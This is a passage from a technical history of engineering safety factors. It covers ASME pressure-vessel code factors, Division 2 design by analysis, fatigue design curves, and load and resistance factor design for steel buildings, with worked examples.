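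The evidence for the return to 5 after the war is weaker, since Bernstein and Yoder don't mention it. In another forum thread, jharris3's *1949 Code Allowables*, an engineer reports that the allowable stress for a common steel with an ultimate strength of 55,000 psi was 11,000 psi in the 1949 edition and 13,750 psi in 1952, which imply factors of 5 and 4. According to a reply, the factor returned to 4 in the 1950 edition. The thread also gives 13,750 psi for 1943, which contradicts that year's printed edition unless the writer meant the wartime exception. The safest reading is that the printed factor was 5 through most of the 1940s, makers could use 4 during the war, and 4 became the ordinary rule in about 1950.

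The official reason for the wartime cut was a shortage of steel, which was needed elsewhere. ASME accepted a lower safety factor whether or not anyone had learned enough to justify it. Once manufacturers had built vessels with a factor of 4, the committee could see how they performed. The forum writer who gives the 1950 date presumes that few of them had caused trouble.

### The reasons for 3.5

Bernstein and Yoder trace the next cut to foreign competition. Most other countries based allowable stress on yield strength alone, without applying a factor of about 4 to ultimate strength as the American code did. Their manufacturers could therefore use thinner walls, and American firms were becoming less competitive in world markets. In 1996 ASME's committees asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a research group with close ties to them, whether they could safely reduce the factor.

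The council reviewed the improvements in boiler and pressure-vessel construction since the early 1940s and recommended reducing the factor. The Welding Research Council published two reports on the question in *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998). ASME approved code cases with the new factor in mid-1998, although some states were reluctant to accept them or had no quick way to do so. The 1999 addenda to the 1998 edition then changed the factor from 4 to 3.5 for both power boilers and Division 1 vessels. A draft of the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *Regulation Filing and Publication* adopts that edition and its addenda by reference, including the new factor for power boilers.

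The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), summarising an article in ASME's magazine, gives four technical reasons for the cut. Steelmaking had improved, so there were fewer weak plates for the factor to cover. Engineers had a better understanding of fracture toughness, which is a steel's resistance to the sudden spread of a crack. Welding was better, and inspectors had better ways to find flaws without cutting the metal open. Bernstein and Yoder also cite better methods of analysis, a long satisfactory record, and the quality control systems that ASME had required of manufacturers since 1973.

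ASME did not change the separate limit on allowable stress, which is two thirds of yield strength. A designer uses the lower of the two limits. For a steel with an ultimate strength of 70,000 psi and a yield strength of 38,000 psi, the limit based on ultimate strength rises from 17,500 psi (one quarter) to 20,000 psi (1/3.5). Both figures are below the yield limit of about 25,300 psi, so the allowable stress rises by the full 14%. If the same steel had a yield strength of 28,000 psi, the yield limit would be about 18,700 psi, and the allowable stress would rise by less than 7%. For this reason, Bernstein and Yoder expected few allowable stresses to rise by the full 14%.

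### One vessel under three factors

Section VIII's formula for the minimum wall thickness of a cylinder is t = PR/(SE − 0.6P), where t is the thickness in inches, P is the working pressure in psi, R is the inside radius in inches and S is the allowable stress. E is the strength of the joint as a fraction of the strength of solid plate, so it is 1 for a seamless shell. The 0.6P term corrects for the thickness of the wall. Without it, the formula relates stress, pressure and diameter in the same way as the French formula.

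A seamless vessel with a radius R of 30 inches and a working pressure P of 300 psi is made of steel with an ultimate strength of 70,000 psi. With a factor of 5, the allowable stress S is 14,000 psi, and the wall must be PR/(S − 0.6P) = 9,000/13,820 = 0.65 inches thick.

| Factor | When it applied | Allowable stress, psi | Wall, inches |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | Before the war, and in the 1943 edition | 14,000 | 0.65 |
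| 4 | As a wartime exception, then generally from about 1950 | 17,500 | 0.52 |
| 3.5 | From the 1999 addenda | 20,000 | 0.45 |

The two cuts together removed 30% of the steel from this wall. They also made it less tolerant of wear. If unnoticed corrosion takes an eighth of an inch off the inside, the factor of 5 falls to 4.0 and the factor of 3.5 falls to 2.5.

For this reason the 1943 rules already treated corrosion separately, advising designers to add a uniform thickness to any part that would corrode. If nobody had experience with a vessel's contents, the rules recommended inspecting the vessel frequently until the owner knew how fast the metal was corroding, then using that rate to schedule later inspections and estimate the vessel's safe life.

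The factor still covers some uncertainty. Division 1 doesn't require the designer to calculate the higher local stresses, for instance where the shell meets its rounded end. The factor and rules about shape together cover those stresses.

### What pressure tests add

Makers prefer to proof-test a new vessel with water because water hardly compresses, so a vessel that fails usually leaks or splits instead of exploding. The 2010s editions of Division 1 set this hydrostatic test at 1.3 times the working pressure, with a correction for temperature. The vessel in the example has to hold 390 psi, which produces a stress of about 26,000 psi in its 0.45-inch wall, or 37% of the steel's ultimate strength.

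The pressure test can reveal a leak, a bad weld or a plate of the wrong steel. It shows that the vessel had a factor of at least 1.3 on the day of the test. The evidence for the rest of the 3.5 comes from the formula and from steel samples that the mill pulled until they broke. The gap between the tested factor and the design factor was even larger under the 1943 rules for cast iron. Those rules required most cast-iron vessels to hold twice their working pressure in a test, but set the allowable tension at about a tenth of the iron's nominal strength. They also prohibited cast iron for lethal liquids and gases.

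Makers can test some vessels with compressed air instead, at 1.1 times the working pressure. Oland and colleagues found that a fire could put more pressure on a vessel than this test does, because the code lets the pressure rise to 1.21 times the working level if the vessel is exposed to fire. In the example, the test would stop at 330 psi, but a fire could raise the pressure to 363 psi. They suggested that the regulator raise the test pressure to at least 1.21 times the working pressure for vessels at liquefied natural gas plants.

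When the code has no reliable formula for a part's shape, the maker can build a full-size sample, fill it with water and raise the pressure until it bursts. Division 1's editions of the 2010s divide the bursting pressure by 4 to get the permitted working pressure. They also adjust for the sample's steel, which is often stronger than the minimum the maker ordered. If the sample bursts at 1,600 psi and its steel has a strength of 80,000 psi instead of the specified 70,000, the part may work at 1,600/4 × 70/80 = 350 psi. The factor of 4 is higher than 3.5, even though a burst test measures the strength of the actual shape. One sample can't show how much the next one will differ.

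### Indiana's rule for older vessels

The change to 3.5 raised a problem for vessels built when the factor was 4. An owner could repeat the old calculation with the new, higher allowable stress and claim that the same vessel was now safe at a higher pressure, or still safe after its wall had worn thin. Indiana's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board expected many such claims. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Section's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* records that in March 2007 the board unanimously reaffirmed that nobody could use a stress higher than the one in the edition of the code under which the vessel was built.

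Suppose a maker built the example vessel with a factor of 4 and the minimum wall of 0.52 inches, and corrosion has since thinned the wall to 0.46 inches. At the new allowable stress, the vessel needs only 0.45 inches, so the owner could keep running it at 300 psi. In Indiana, however, the owner has to repair the vessel or lower the pressure to about 265 psi.

The board was concerned about the number of claims it expected, but its rule also has a good technical argument behind it. ASME justified the 3.5 by improvements in steel, welding and inspection, and a vessel built in 1960 still has its original steel and welds. The National Board's *NB 132*, a model law for states, is consistent with this caution because it treats an increase in a vessel's permitted pressure as an alteration even if the vessel is physically unchanged.

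### Whether safety fell after the cuts

The direct way to find out would be to compare failures per vessel per year for vessels with factors of 5, 4 and 3.5, but neither ASME nor Bernstein and Yoder give those rates. ASME calls the safety record of vessels built to its code outstanding, but it gives no rates and is judging its own work. The research council that recommended 3.5 reviewed technology. Oland and colleagues compared the rules in the 1992 and 2015 editions, from before and after the last cut, not failure rates.

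Lowering the factor should have little effect on bursting from simple overload. The 1943 rules required safety valves that kept the pressure from rising more than 10% above the permitted maximum. At 10% over, a sound vessel with a factor of 3.5 still has a factor of 3.2, and even at the 21% allowed in a fire it has 2.9. A cut is more dangerous for a vessel with a bad weld or a corroded wall, which is where inspection matters.

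Hartford's inspectors found fewer dangerous defects in boilers over time, even while safety factors stayed near five. Cook gives totals from the insurer's magazine, *The Locomotive*, for 1866 to 1920 and for 1920 alone. From these, inspectors found about 17 dangerous defects per 100 internal inspections from 1866 to 1919, and about 6 in 1920. The first edition of ASME's code was only five years old in 1920 and applied mainly to new boilers, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, such as better construction, better care and the repair of defects that inspectors found. More frequent inspections would also leave fewer defects to find each time, and the figures cover only boilers that Hartford inspected.

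The later cuts came with more supervision. A draft of the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR* (2017) requires insurers' inspectors to hold a National Board commission, and its definition of an authorized manufacturer includes an ASME certificate. The boiler code grew from 114 pages to more than 16,000 by 2001, although nuclear plants account for many of them. Because the factor fell while these controls were being added, the record does not show how much of the safety came from inspection and certification. It does suggest that 3.5 was workable with these controls, but it does not support using 3.5 in 1915, when most of them did not exist.

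Bernstein and Yoder report that new laboratory tests and experience from vessels in service also sometimes led ASME's committees to lower the allowable stresses for high temperatures significantly. The fixed safety factor had not protected earlier designs from an overestimate of the steel's strength. The committees found the error because people kept testing the steel and reporting how the vessels performed.

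## Pressure vessels designed by analysis: a smaller factor for each known way to fail

In 1968 ASME published a second set of rules for pressure vessels, Section VIII Division 2, as an alternative to Division 1. The new rules allowed up to a third more stress on the same steel, but required the designer to calculate the local stresses that Division 1 covered with its safety factor and rules about shape.

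ASME (1969) set out the reasoning in a criteria document. A special committee had been looking for ways to permit higher stresses without making vessels less safe. It concluded that detailed calculation could replace part of the old factor, which "really reflected lack of knowledge" of local stresses. The committee wrote such rules for nuclear vessels first, because they are difficult and sometimes impossible to inspect in service. In 1963 it returned to other pressure vessels. Much of its evidence on fatigue came from the Pressure Vessel Research Committee, a non-profit body funded by makers and users. That body later became the research council that recommended 3.5 for Division 1.

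### What the designer did for a thinner wall

At that time, Division 1 limited the stress in a steel wall to a quarter of ultimate strength or five eighths of yield strength, whichever was lower. Division 2 raised these fractions to a third and two thirds. For the steel in the earlier example, with an ultimate strength of 70,000 psi and a yield strength of 38,000 psi, the allowable stress rose from 17,500 to about 23,300 psi. The wall of the example vessel could be thinned from 0.52 inches to about 0.39.

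The committee considered the increase safe because the factor no longer had to cover areas that nobody had analysed. But it couldn't apply one higher limit everywhere. The stress at the root of a notch can be several times the average stress in the wall, and a vessel can withstand that for years, but the same stress through the full thickness would burst it. A limit high enough for the notch would be dangerous for the wall, so the committee sorted stresses by the damage they could do and gave each kind its own limit.

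Division 2 also changed how designers combine stresses that act in different directions. Division 1 in effect uses only the largest stress. Division 2 used the difference between the largest and the smallest, which predicts yielding better. A third method fit most experiments slightly better still, but the committee chose the difference because it was easier to apply and a little more cautious. In a thin cylinder, the Division 1 and Division 2 methods give nearly the same result. If the wall of the example vessel carries 23,000 psi around its circumference and the contents press on it with 300 psi, they differ by about 1%.

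### Eight ways to fail

The criteria document lists eight failure modes. The 1968 rules dealt with them very differently:

| Failure mode | How Division 2 dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Too much elastic deformation, including buckling | Special limits that depend on shape and stiffness |
| Too much permanent deformation, ending in bursting | A limit on primary stress |
| Brittle fracture | Choice of material |
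| Creep, the slow stretching of hot metal, and the rupture it leads to | No rules; Division 2 excluded such temperatures |
| Incremental collapse, in which each load cycle adds some distortion | A limit on primary plus secondary stress |
| Fatigue within a few thousand cycles | A limit on peak stress, from a fatigue curve |
| Stress corrosion | Left to the designer |
| Corrosion fatigue | Left to the designer |

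Calculated stress is a good guide to only some of these ways to fail. In stress corrosion, for example, a chemical that barely attacks an unstressed metal makes it crack under tension, and this happens only with certain combinations of alloy and chemical. Using a larger factor on strength wouldn't help the designer identify which combinations to avoid.

*Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) compares the code's 2007 and 2021 editions using the same eight modes. ASME still leaves corrosion largely to the user or the user's agent, who knows what the vessel will contain and must make sure that the material suits the service. The code sets no mandatory corrosion allowance.

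### Primary, secondary and peak stress

Primary stress balances an outside load, such as the pressure of the contents. If it exceeds the yield strength through the whole thickness, the wall keeps stretching, and only the hardening of the steel as it stretches can prevent failure. Secondary stress arises when one part of the vessel restrains another, such as when a hot section tries to expand against a cooler one. A little yielding relieves it. Peak stress is the highest stress in a small area, such as the edge of a hole. It causes no significant distortion and matters mainly because it can start a fatigue crack.

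The rules express the limits as multiples of the basic allowable stress, S<sub>m</sub>. In the example steel, S<sub>m</sub> is 23,300 psi.

| Calculated stress | Limit | At most, as a share of yield | At most, as a share of ultimate | Example steel, psi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Primary, averaged through the wall | S<sub>m</sub> | 2/3 | 1/3 | 23,300 |
| Primary, averaged through the wall in a small region | 1.5 S<sub>m</sub> | 1 | 1/2 | 35,000 |
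| Primary, average plus bending | 1.5 S<sub>m</sub> | 1 | 1/2 | 35,000 |
| Primary plus secondary | 3 S<sub>m</sub> | 2 | 1 | 70,000 |

The limits on primary stress are based on when a simple bar collapses. A bar under tension collapses when the stress reaches its yield strength, so a limit of two thirds of yield leaves a factor of 1.5. When a bar bends, its outer surfaces yield first, and the metal inside can still carry more load. A bar of rectangular section collapses only at 1.5 times the load that first makes its surface yield. Calculated bending stress can therefore reach the full yield strength and still leave a factor of 1.5.

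The factor is lower for some combinations of tension and bending. If average tension is at its limit of two thirds of yield and bending adds the remaining third, all the loads together can grow by only about 27% before the bar collapses. The committee knew that the factor varied, but thought that a rule to make it uniform would be needlessly complicated. The calculation ignores hardening, so a vessel of ductile steel can normally carry somewhat more load than calculated.

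The limit for primary plus secondary stress looks alarming, because 70,000 psi is the stress at which the example steel breaks. But this is a calculated stress, worked out as if the steel never yielded. Suppose that every time a vessel heats up, it stretches a strip of its wall by a fixed amount that would produce 70,000 psi in perfectly elastic steel:

1. On the first heating, the stress rises to 38,000 psi and stays there while the strip yields.
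2. When the vessel cools and forces the strip back to its original length, the stress falls by 70,000 psi. The strip ends up in compression at 32,000 psi.
3. On the next heating, the stress goes from 32,000 psi of compression to 38,000 psi of tension. The strip doesn't yield this time, or on any later heating of the same size.

Engineers call this shakedown. It is possible up to a calculated stress of twice the yield strength, here 76,000 psi, at which cooling brings the strip just to the point of yielding in compression. At 90,000 psi the strip would yield on every heating and every cooling. Depending on the other loads, the vessel could then distort a little more with each cycle or crack by fatigue.

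Slightly exceeding the two theoretical limits also has different consequences. The bar collapses at 1.5 times yield in primary bending, so the committee set the permitted value well below that. At twice yield in secondary stress, the metal only begins to yield repeatedly, so the committee let designers go that far.

The committee relied partly on judgment to classify stresses. In a small region, primary stress averaged through the wall behaves more like secondary stress, because neighbouring metal takes over some of the load when the region yields. The committee still classed it as primary, since the shift in load might distort the vessel too much. It also published a table that assigns most common situations to a category, so that designers would rely on the code writers' judgment instead of their own. The category definitions also make an exception for the stress from a temperature difference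 through the wall of a cylinder, based on the committee's opinion that this was safe.

### The fatigue curve

Division 1 had no rules to prevent fatigue failure. Engineers knew fatigue mainly from rotating machinery and aircraft, where parts go through millions of load cycles, and they looked for a stress that a part could withstand indefinitely. A pressure vessel may go through only a few thousand cycles. Steel fails that early only if it yields in each cycle. This yielding usually happens in a small area, such as the root of a notch, while the metal around it stays elastic.

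The surrounding metal determines how far that small area stretches. Laboratories therefore stretched and compressed small polished bars by fixed amounts until they failed, and multiplied the strain by the steel's stiffness to get a number in units of stress. This number can be far higher than the steel's ultimate strength, because it isn't a real stress. A designer can still compare it with stresses calculated as if the steel stayed elastic, because those are the same kind of number.

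The committee fitted a curve to the results and, where necessary, lowered it to allow for steady tension in the metal, such as welding can leave behind. It then lowered the curve again at each point, by a factor of 2 on stress or 20 on the number of cycles, whichever was more cautious.

Suppose bars fail on average after 1,000 cycles at 250,000 psi, 20,000 cycles at 80,000 psi, a million cycles at 37,000 psi and 20 million cycles at 32,000 psi. For a vessel that must last 1,000 cycles, halving the stress gives 125,000 psi, while using the stress at which bars last 20 times as long gives 80,000 psi. The lower stress is the limit, so here the factor of 20 sets it. For a vessel that must last a million cycles, the factor of 20 gives 32,000 psi and halving the stress gives 18,500 psi, so the factor of 2 sets the limit. The factor of 20 hardly lowers the stress at long lives because the curve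 of stress against cycles is nearly flat there. Lower and colleagues put the border between low-cycle and high-cycle fatigue at about 10,000 cycles.

Most vessels go through stress cycles of several sizes. For each size, the designer divides the expected number of cycles by the number the curve allows. These fractions must add up to no more than 1. In ASME's example, a vessel goes through 1,000 pressure cycles and 10,000 heating cycles. Pressure adds 20,000 psi of stress at one point and heat adds 70,000. The designer has to count 1,000 cycles from zero to 90,000 psi and 9,000 cycles from 20,000 to 90,000 psi, because counting pressure and heat separately would miss the largest swings. If the curve allowed 4,000 of the larger cycles and 18,000 of the smaller, the vessel would use up 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 of its permitted life.

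This sum ignores the order of the cycles. Large cycles early in a vessel's life speed up failure, while small cycles followed by steadily larger ones can raise the total to 4 or 5 before the metal fails. ASME knew of more accurate methods that required the detailed order of the cycles, which a designer is unlikely to know in advance.

### Why 20 did not mean twenty lives

ASME warned against expecting a vessel to run safely for twenty times its specified life. The factors had to cover scatter in the test results and the differences between a polished laboratory bar and a real vessel.

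The Pressure Vessel Research Committee checked the curve on whole vessels. It used strain gauges to measure the peak stresses in model vessels 12 inches across and full-size ones 3 feet across, then pressurised them repeatedly. It found no cracks at any stress below the allowable level, and no crack went through a wall in less than three times the permitted number of cycles. The lowest margin in cycles for a real vessel was therefore closer to 3 than to 20.

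Later tests, reviewed in a 2014 draft report by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gave a wider range. In one series, all 26 piping components lasted more than 20 times the permitted number of cycles, and most lasted more than 100 times. In another, the multiple for carbon-steel elbows ran from 118 to 2,500, but for butt welds around pipes it was as low as 6. Southwest Research Institute found cracks about 5 mm deep in 3-foot vessels soon after the vessels had passed the number of cycles on the design curve. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, some welds in a pipe taken from an old reactor, including flawed ones, cracked earlier than the curve predicted.

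The same factor of 20 was thus far more than enough for some parts and too little for others. Much of the extra life came from cautious stress calculations, which assumed worse temperature changes than the plants experienced. As the NRC points out, better computer models now let designers use less cautious assumptions, so a factor that worked with the old calculations may leave a smaller margin with the new ones.

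Unlike the old factor of 4, the 20 has a recorded breakdown. The NRC took the original parts from ASME's criteria for nuclear vessels and estimated each of them again from later data:

| What the factor covers | ASME's original value | NRC's range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Differences between batches of steel, and scatter | 2.0 | 2.1–2.8 |
| Size | 2.5 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Surface finish and similar effects | 4.0 | 1.5–3.5 |
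| Order of the load cycles | not included | 1.0–2.0 |
| Product | 20 | about 3–27 |

The draft gives 4.7 as the lowest product, but its figures multiply to 3.15. The worst values multiply to more than 20, but few parts would combine the worst steel with the roughest surface and the worst order of loads. The NRC ran 25,000 simulations for each of three types of steel. A factor of about 9 to 10 covered 95% of cases, and about 10 to 11.5 covered 98%. The NRC concluded that 10 was adequate but kept 12, the figure in its earlier report, until more data confirmed the result. It acknowledged that choosing 95% was arbitrary, though consistent with its usual practice.

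A study sponsored by the Pressure Vessel Research Council reached the opposite conclusion, that ASME should keep the factors of 2 and 20 because there were too many unknowns. The simulations are better evidence for the four effects they include, but they don't show how much of the old 20 protected vessels from other effects, one of which turned out to be hot reactor water.

### Hot water in reactors

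ASME named "environment" among the effects that the 2 and the 20 should cover, but the tests behind the curve took place in air, mostly at room temperature. Later experiments in Japan and the United States showed that steel can fail much sooner in hot reactor water. *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials* (Chopra and Stevens, 2018), the final version of the NRC's report, found that under some conditions the water shortens fatigue life by a factor of about 12 for austenitic stainless steels, 3 for nickel-chromium-iron alloys, and 17 for carbon and low-alloy steels. Dividing the 20 by 17 leaves a factor of only about 1.2 to cover scatter, size and surface finish.

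The NRC's remedy was a separate correction for water, F<sub>en</sub>, which is the steel's life in air divided by its life in water. It depends on the temperature, how fast the steel is stretched, the oxygen in the water and, for some steels, their sulphur content. Below a certain strain it is 1, so the water makes no difference. The designer multiplies the fraction of life used in air by F<sub>en</sub>. With an F<sub>en</sub> of 4, a part that uses 0.75 of its life in air would use 3.0 in water and fail the check.

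The general factor could then fall to 12 even though the rules as a whole became much stricter for parts in the worst conditions, where the combined factor is about 200 (12 × 17). In milder conditions, a designer wouldn't have to allow for damage that the water doesn't cause. NRC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Effects of Light-Water Reactor Water Environments* (2018) announced a revised guide to the methods that the regulator's staff accept.

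Industry researchers thought the existing reserve was large enough, at least for carbon and low-alloy steels. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, concluded that a factor of 3 within the existing 20 fully covered the effect of water under real operating conditions. Deardorff and Smith, two engineers whom the NRC cites, estimated that the full calculation overstated how much of their life reactor nozzles had used, by a factor of 60 in one type of plant and 90 in another. Accounting for water reduced those factors to about 12 and 20. The industry's argument is reasonable for plants whose designers used the older, cautious stress calculations, but weaker where a newer analysis has already used up that reserve.

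The data also showed an error in the curve itself. For austenitic stainless steel at low strains, ASME's average curve predicted longer lives than specimens had in the experiments, even in air. ASME adopted a corrected design curve in 2009.

### Leaving hot vessels out

Above a certain temperature, which depends on the alloy, steel under a steady load keeps stretching slowly. This creep changes how stress spreads through a vessel, so a stress calculated on the first day may be wrong a year later. Repeated loading makes the problem harder. In 1969 ASME said it had not yet been possible to write complete rules for design by analysis at these temperatures.

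ASME therefore ended Division 2's tables of allowable stress below the temperatures at which creep becomes significant. While researchers worked on the new rules, engineers could go on building hotter vessels under the older ones. Division 1 and the rules for power boilers covered creep, with limits drawn from experience and a larger general factor, and ASME considered those limits satisfactory.

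This was safer than adding an extra factor to Division 2, which might not have been enough. The lower factor of 3 depended on the designer knowing the local stresses, and in a creeping vessel the designer didn't know them. The exclusion was also easy to apply, because temperature is simple to measure and research had shown roughly how hot each alloy could get before creep became a problem.

According to Lower and colleagues, ASME bases its creep limits on the stress that ruptures a material after 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, and on a creep rate of one ten-millionth per hour, which stretches the material by 1% over the same period. Yet ASME's official position has been that a design in the creep range has no implied maximum duration. For a vessel that operates in that range for forty years, the limits rest partly on extrapolation.

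### The 2007 rewrite

ASME completely rewrote Division 2 in 2007 and lowered the factor on ultimate strength from 3 to 2.4. The 1998 WRC reports, which supported the change to 3.5 in Division 1, had also examined Division 2's factor. *Modernization of Pressure Vessel Design Codes ASME*, a 2007 paper introducing the new edition, attributes the new approach to progress in understanding how vessels fail, materials science, nondestructive inspection, and computer-aided design.

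The limit of two thirds of yield strength stayed, as it did when Division 1 changed to 3.5, so many vessels gained less than the new factor suggests. That limit holds the example steel to about 25,300 psi, which leaves an actual factor of nearly 2.8 on ultimate strength. A stronger steel, with an ultimate strength of 80,000 psi and a yield strength of 60,000 psi, gets the full 25% increase in allowable stress, from 26,700 to 33,300 psi.

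The new edition also required better analysis. *Section VIII Division 2 2007 Edition Complete Rewrite*, a post by Steven444 on the Eng-Tips forum, lists updated toughness requirements and limits on local strain for designers who model the steel as it yields. The edition gave welds their own fatigue curves instead of using those for smooth bars. Lower and colleagues add that designers have to check for incremental collapse under every operating load the user lists, even if a screening test exempts the vessel from a full fatigue analysis.

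ASME's *Use of Section VIII, Division 2 2004 Edition thru 2006 Addenda* (2007) let manufacturers keep using the old rules for vessels under contract before July 2009. The factor of 3 later came back as an option. Since the 2017 edition, Division 2 has had two classes of vessel, with a factor of 3.0 for Class 1 and 2.4 for Class 2, according to an abstract by Nathan Barkley listed under ScienceGate's *design margin*.

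Much of the information on which the lower factor depends has to come from the user, who describes the vessel's intended operation in a written specification before design begins. ASME's *Section VIII* (2014), a commentary on Division 2, says the rules contain no extra requirements for vessels holding lethal substances, because the user is better placed than the committee to decide what a particular vessel needs. If the user leaves out a load or a chemical, even a precise analysis may cover the wrong conditions. Lower and colleagues caution that a vessel meeting every rule may still have a factor below 1.5 against collapse if its service is harsher than specified.

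## Steel buildings: from one safety factor to load and resistance factors

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), the steel industry's trade body, adopted its first specification for buildings on 1 June 1923. It let engineers load rolled steel to 18,000 psi in tension. The steel had a yield strength of 33,000 psi, so the factor of safety was 33/18, or 1.83. The boiler code's factor of five was larger partly because ASME measured it against ultimate strength, while AISC used the lower yield strength.

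Wisconsin's 1926 state building code also permitted 18,000 psi, according to a copy from the state's safety department, Wisconsin DSPS.

According to slides from AISC (2016), the 1923 specification's allowable stresses applied only if the steel was "suitable, of uniform quality" and free of defects that affected its strength, and if the designer did the computations properly. The factor of 1.83 was therefore nominally for sound steel and correct calculations. In practice it must also have covered some bad steel and some mistakes, because nobody could prevent them all.

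By 1936, thirteen years later, AISC had decided that 1.83 was too high. That year it raised the permitted stress to 20,000 psi, which cut the factor to 1.65 and saved 10% of the steel in a bar under tension. AISC based the change on experience with the old figure, and nobody had calculated the risk at either stress. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, describes a typical factor of 5/3 on yield as a value judgment by the people who wrote the standards. He thinks such judgment works well while a technology changes slowly enough for engineers to learn from experience.

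The evidence for that judgment was mostly a lack of reported problems. In *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), Galambos inferred that buildings designed to AISC's rules had an acceptable chance of failure because there had been no serious and consistent complaints. This is reasonable evidence that the factor was not far too low, but it can't show whether the factor was higher than necessary or whether some beams were much safer than others.

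### Two kinds of load under one factor

Engineers can calculate the weight of a building, called the dead load, fairly accurately from the drawings. The live load, which is the weight of people, furniture and stored goods, is much harder to predict. Under the old rules, called allowable stress design, an engineer added the two loads and applied one factor to the total, so a predictable load got the same margin as an uncertain one.

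*Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (National Bureau of Standards, 1980) compares two concrete roofs designed for the same snow with the same allowable stresses, one a heavy slab on beams and the other a light folded plate. Most of the load on the heavy roof is its own weight, so an unusually snowy winter increases its total load by a smaller fraction. The heavy roof is therefore less likely to fail, although both have the same factor of safety.

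A single safety factor can be less reliable when two loads act against each other. The study describes a tower made of a material that breaks at 200 psi in tension. The tower's weight compresses its base by 400 psi, and the design wind pulls on one side with 500 psi. The net tension is 100 psi, half the strength, so the factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by 20%, the pull is 600 psi, the net tension is 200 psi, and the tower fails. The study notes that engineers had attributed the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this cause.

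### A factor for strength and one for each load

Load and resistance factor design (LRFD) replaces the single factor with several:

φR<sub>n</sub> ≥ Σγ<sub>i</sub>Q<sub>i</sub>

R<sub>n</sub> is the nominal strength of a part, which the designer calculates from the specified strength of the steel and the dimensions in a handbook. The designer multiplies it by the resistance factor φ, which is usually below 1. Q<sub>i</sub> is the nominal effect of one load, such as the bending it causes in a beam, and γ<sub>i</sub> is the factor for that load. Σ means that the designer adds up the factored effects.

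For a floor, the 1980 study recommended 1.2D + 1.6L, where D is the dead load and L the live load. When the wind load W is the main one, it recommended 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L. The second combination uses only half the nominal live load because the worst wind in fifty years is unlikely to occur when the floors are fullest. Allowable stress design handled this more crudely, by permitting a third more stress whenever the combination included wind.

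For loads that oppose each other, the study recommended 0.9D − 1.3W. In the tower, this gives 360 psi of compression from the dead load (D) and 650 psi of tension from the wind (W), a net tension of 290 psi. The material breaks at 200 psi, so the designer would have to change the tower.

The American concrete code already used load and resistance factors, requiring 0.9R<sub>n</sub> to be at least 1.4D + 1.7L. *Proposed AISC LRFD Design Criteria* (1980) contrasts the steel proposals, which had a statistical basis, with that code, whose factors the concrete committee had chosen without a statistical study. From 1961 AISC also offered plastic design, which counts the extra strength a frame has after it first yields. Plastic design applied a factor of 1.7 to both dead and live loads, a number AISC had chosen to match simple beams designed under the older rules.

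### One beam, from test results to β

In Galambos's *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), the reliability index is:

β = ln(R<sub>m</sub>/Q<sub>m</sub>) / √(V<sub>R</sub>² + V<sub>Q</sub>²)

R<sub>m</sub> is the average strength and Q<sub>m</sub> the average load effect. V<sub>R</sub> and V<sub>Q</sub> are their coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by average). The natural logarithm, ln, of the ratio of strength to load is zero when the two are equal, so β still measures the distance from failure in standard deviations, but on a scale of ratios instead of differences. The formula requires only two averages and two measures of scatter, so in principle it would work for an AI capability margin too.

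Consider a simply supported steel beam whose shape allows it to reach its full bending strength without buckling first. The dead load and the live load each cause a nominal bending moment of 100 kilonewton-metres (kNm).

1. The required nominal strength is (1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 100)/0.90 = 311 kNm. The 0.90 is the φ in AISC's 2005 specification.
2. Real beams are a little stronger than the nominal figure. In tests they carried 1.02 times the load that theory predicted, the steel yielded at 1.05 times its specified strength, and the dimensions averaged what the handbook gave. Multiplied together, these make R<sub>m</sub> 1.07 times R<sub>n</sub>, or 333 kNm.
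3. The coefficients of variation for those three ratios are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.05. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a V<sub>R</sub> of 0.13.
4. Dead load averages 1.05 times its nominal value, with a coefficient of variation of 0.10. The greatest live load in fifty years averages its nominal value, with a coefficient of 0.25. So Q<sub>m</sub> is 205 kNm, the combined standard deviation is about 27 kNm, and V<sub>Q</sub> is 0.13.
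5. β is ln(333/205) divided by √(0.13² + 0.13²), which is about 2.6.

Galambos concedes that these statistics involve some judgment, but he calls them the best that a number of experienced people could produce from the available information.

The next table repeats the calculation for other mixtures of load, comparing LRFD with a single factor of 1.67 applied to the same nominal strength. The last column gives the change in the strength the designer must provide under LRFD.

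| Live load ÷ dead load | β with one factor of 1.67 | β with LRFD | Required strength under LRFD |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 11% less |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 7% less |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2% less |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | same |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2% more |

If strength and load follow the assumed distributions, a β of 3.3 means a failure probability of about 1 in 2,000 over fifty years, and a β of 2.3 means about 1 in 100. The same factor of safety produced beams whose calculated risk differed roughly twentyfold. LRFD nearly removes the difference, mainly by requiring less strength in beams that carry mostly dead load.

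To write a code, engineers have to run the calculation the other way, from a chosen β to the factors. The difficulty is that the square root in the formula mixes the uncertainty in strength with the uncertainty in load. In their 1978 paper on steel design, Ravindra and Galambos separated the two with an approximation, which gives:

φ = (R<sub>m</sub>/R<sub>n</sub>) exp(−0.55βV<sub>R</sub>)

Here exp is the exponential function, the inverse of the logarithm, and 0.55 is the constant in the approximation. For the beam, R<sub>m</sub>/R<sub>n</sub> is 1.07 and V<sub>R</sub> is 0.13. A target β of 3.0 gives a φ of 0.86, and a target of 2.6 gives 0.89. AISC used 0.85 for beams in its 1981 draft and 0.90 in its 2005 specification, so the change corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 in β.

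### Existing buildings set the target

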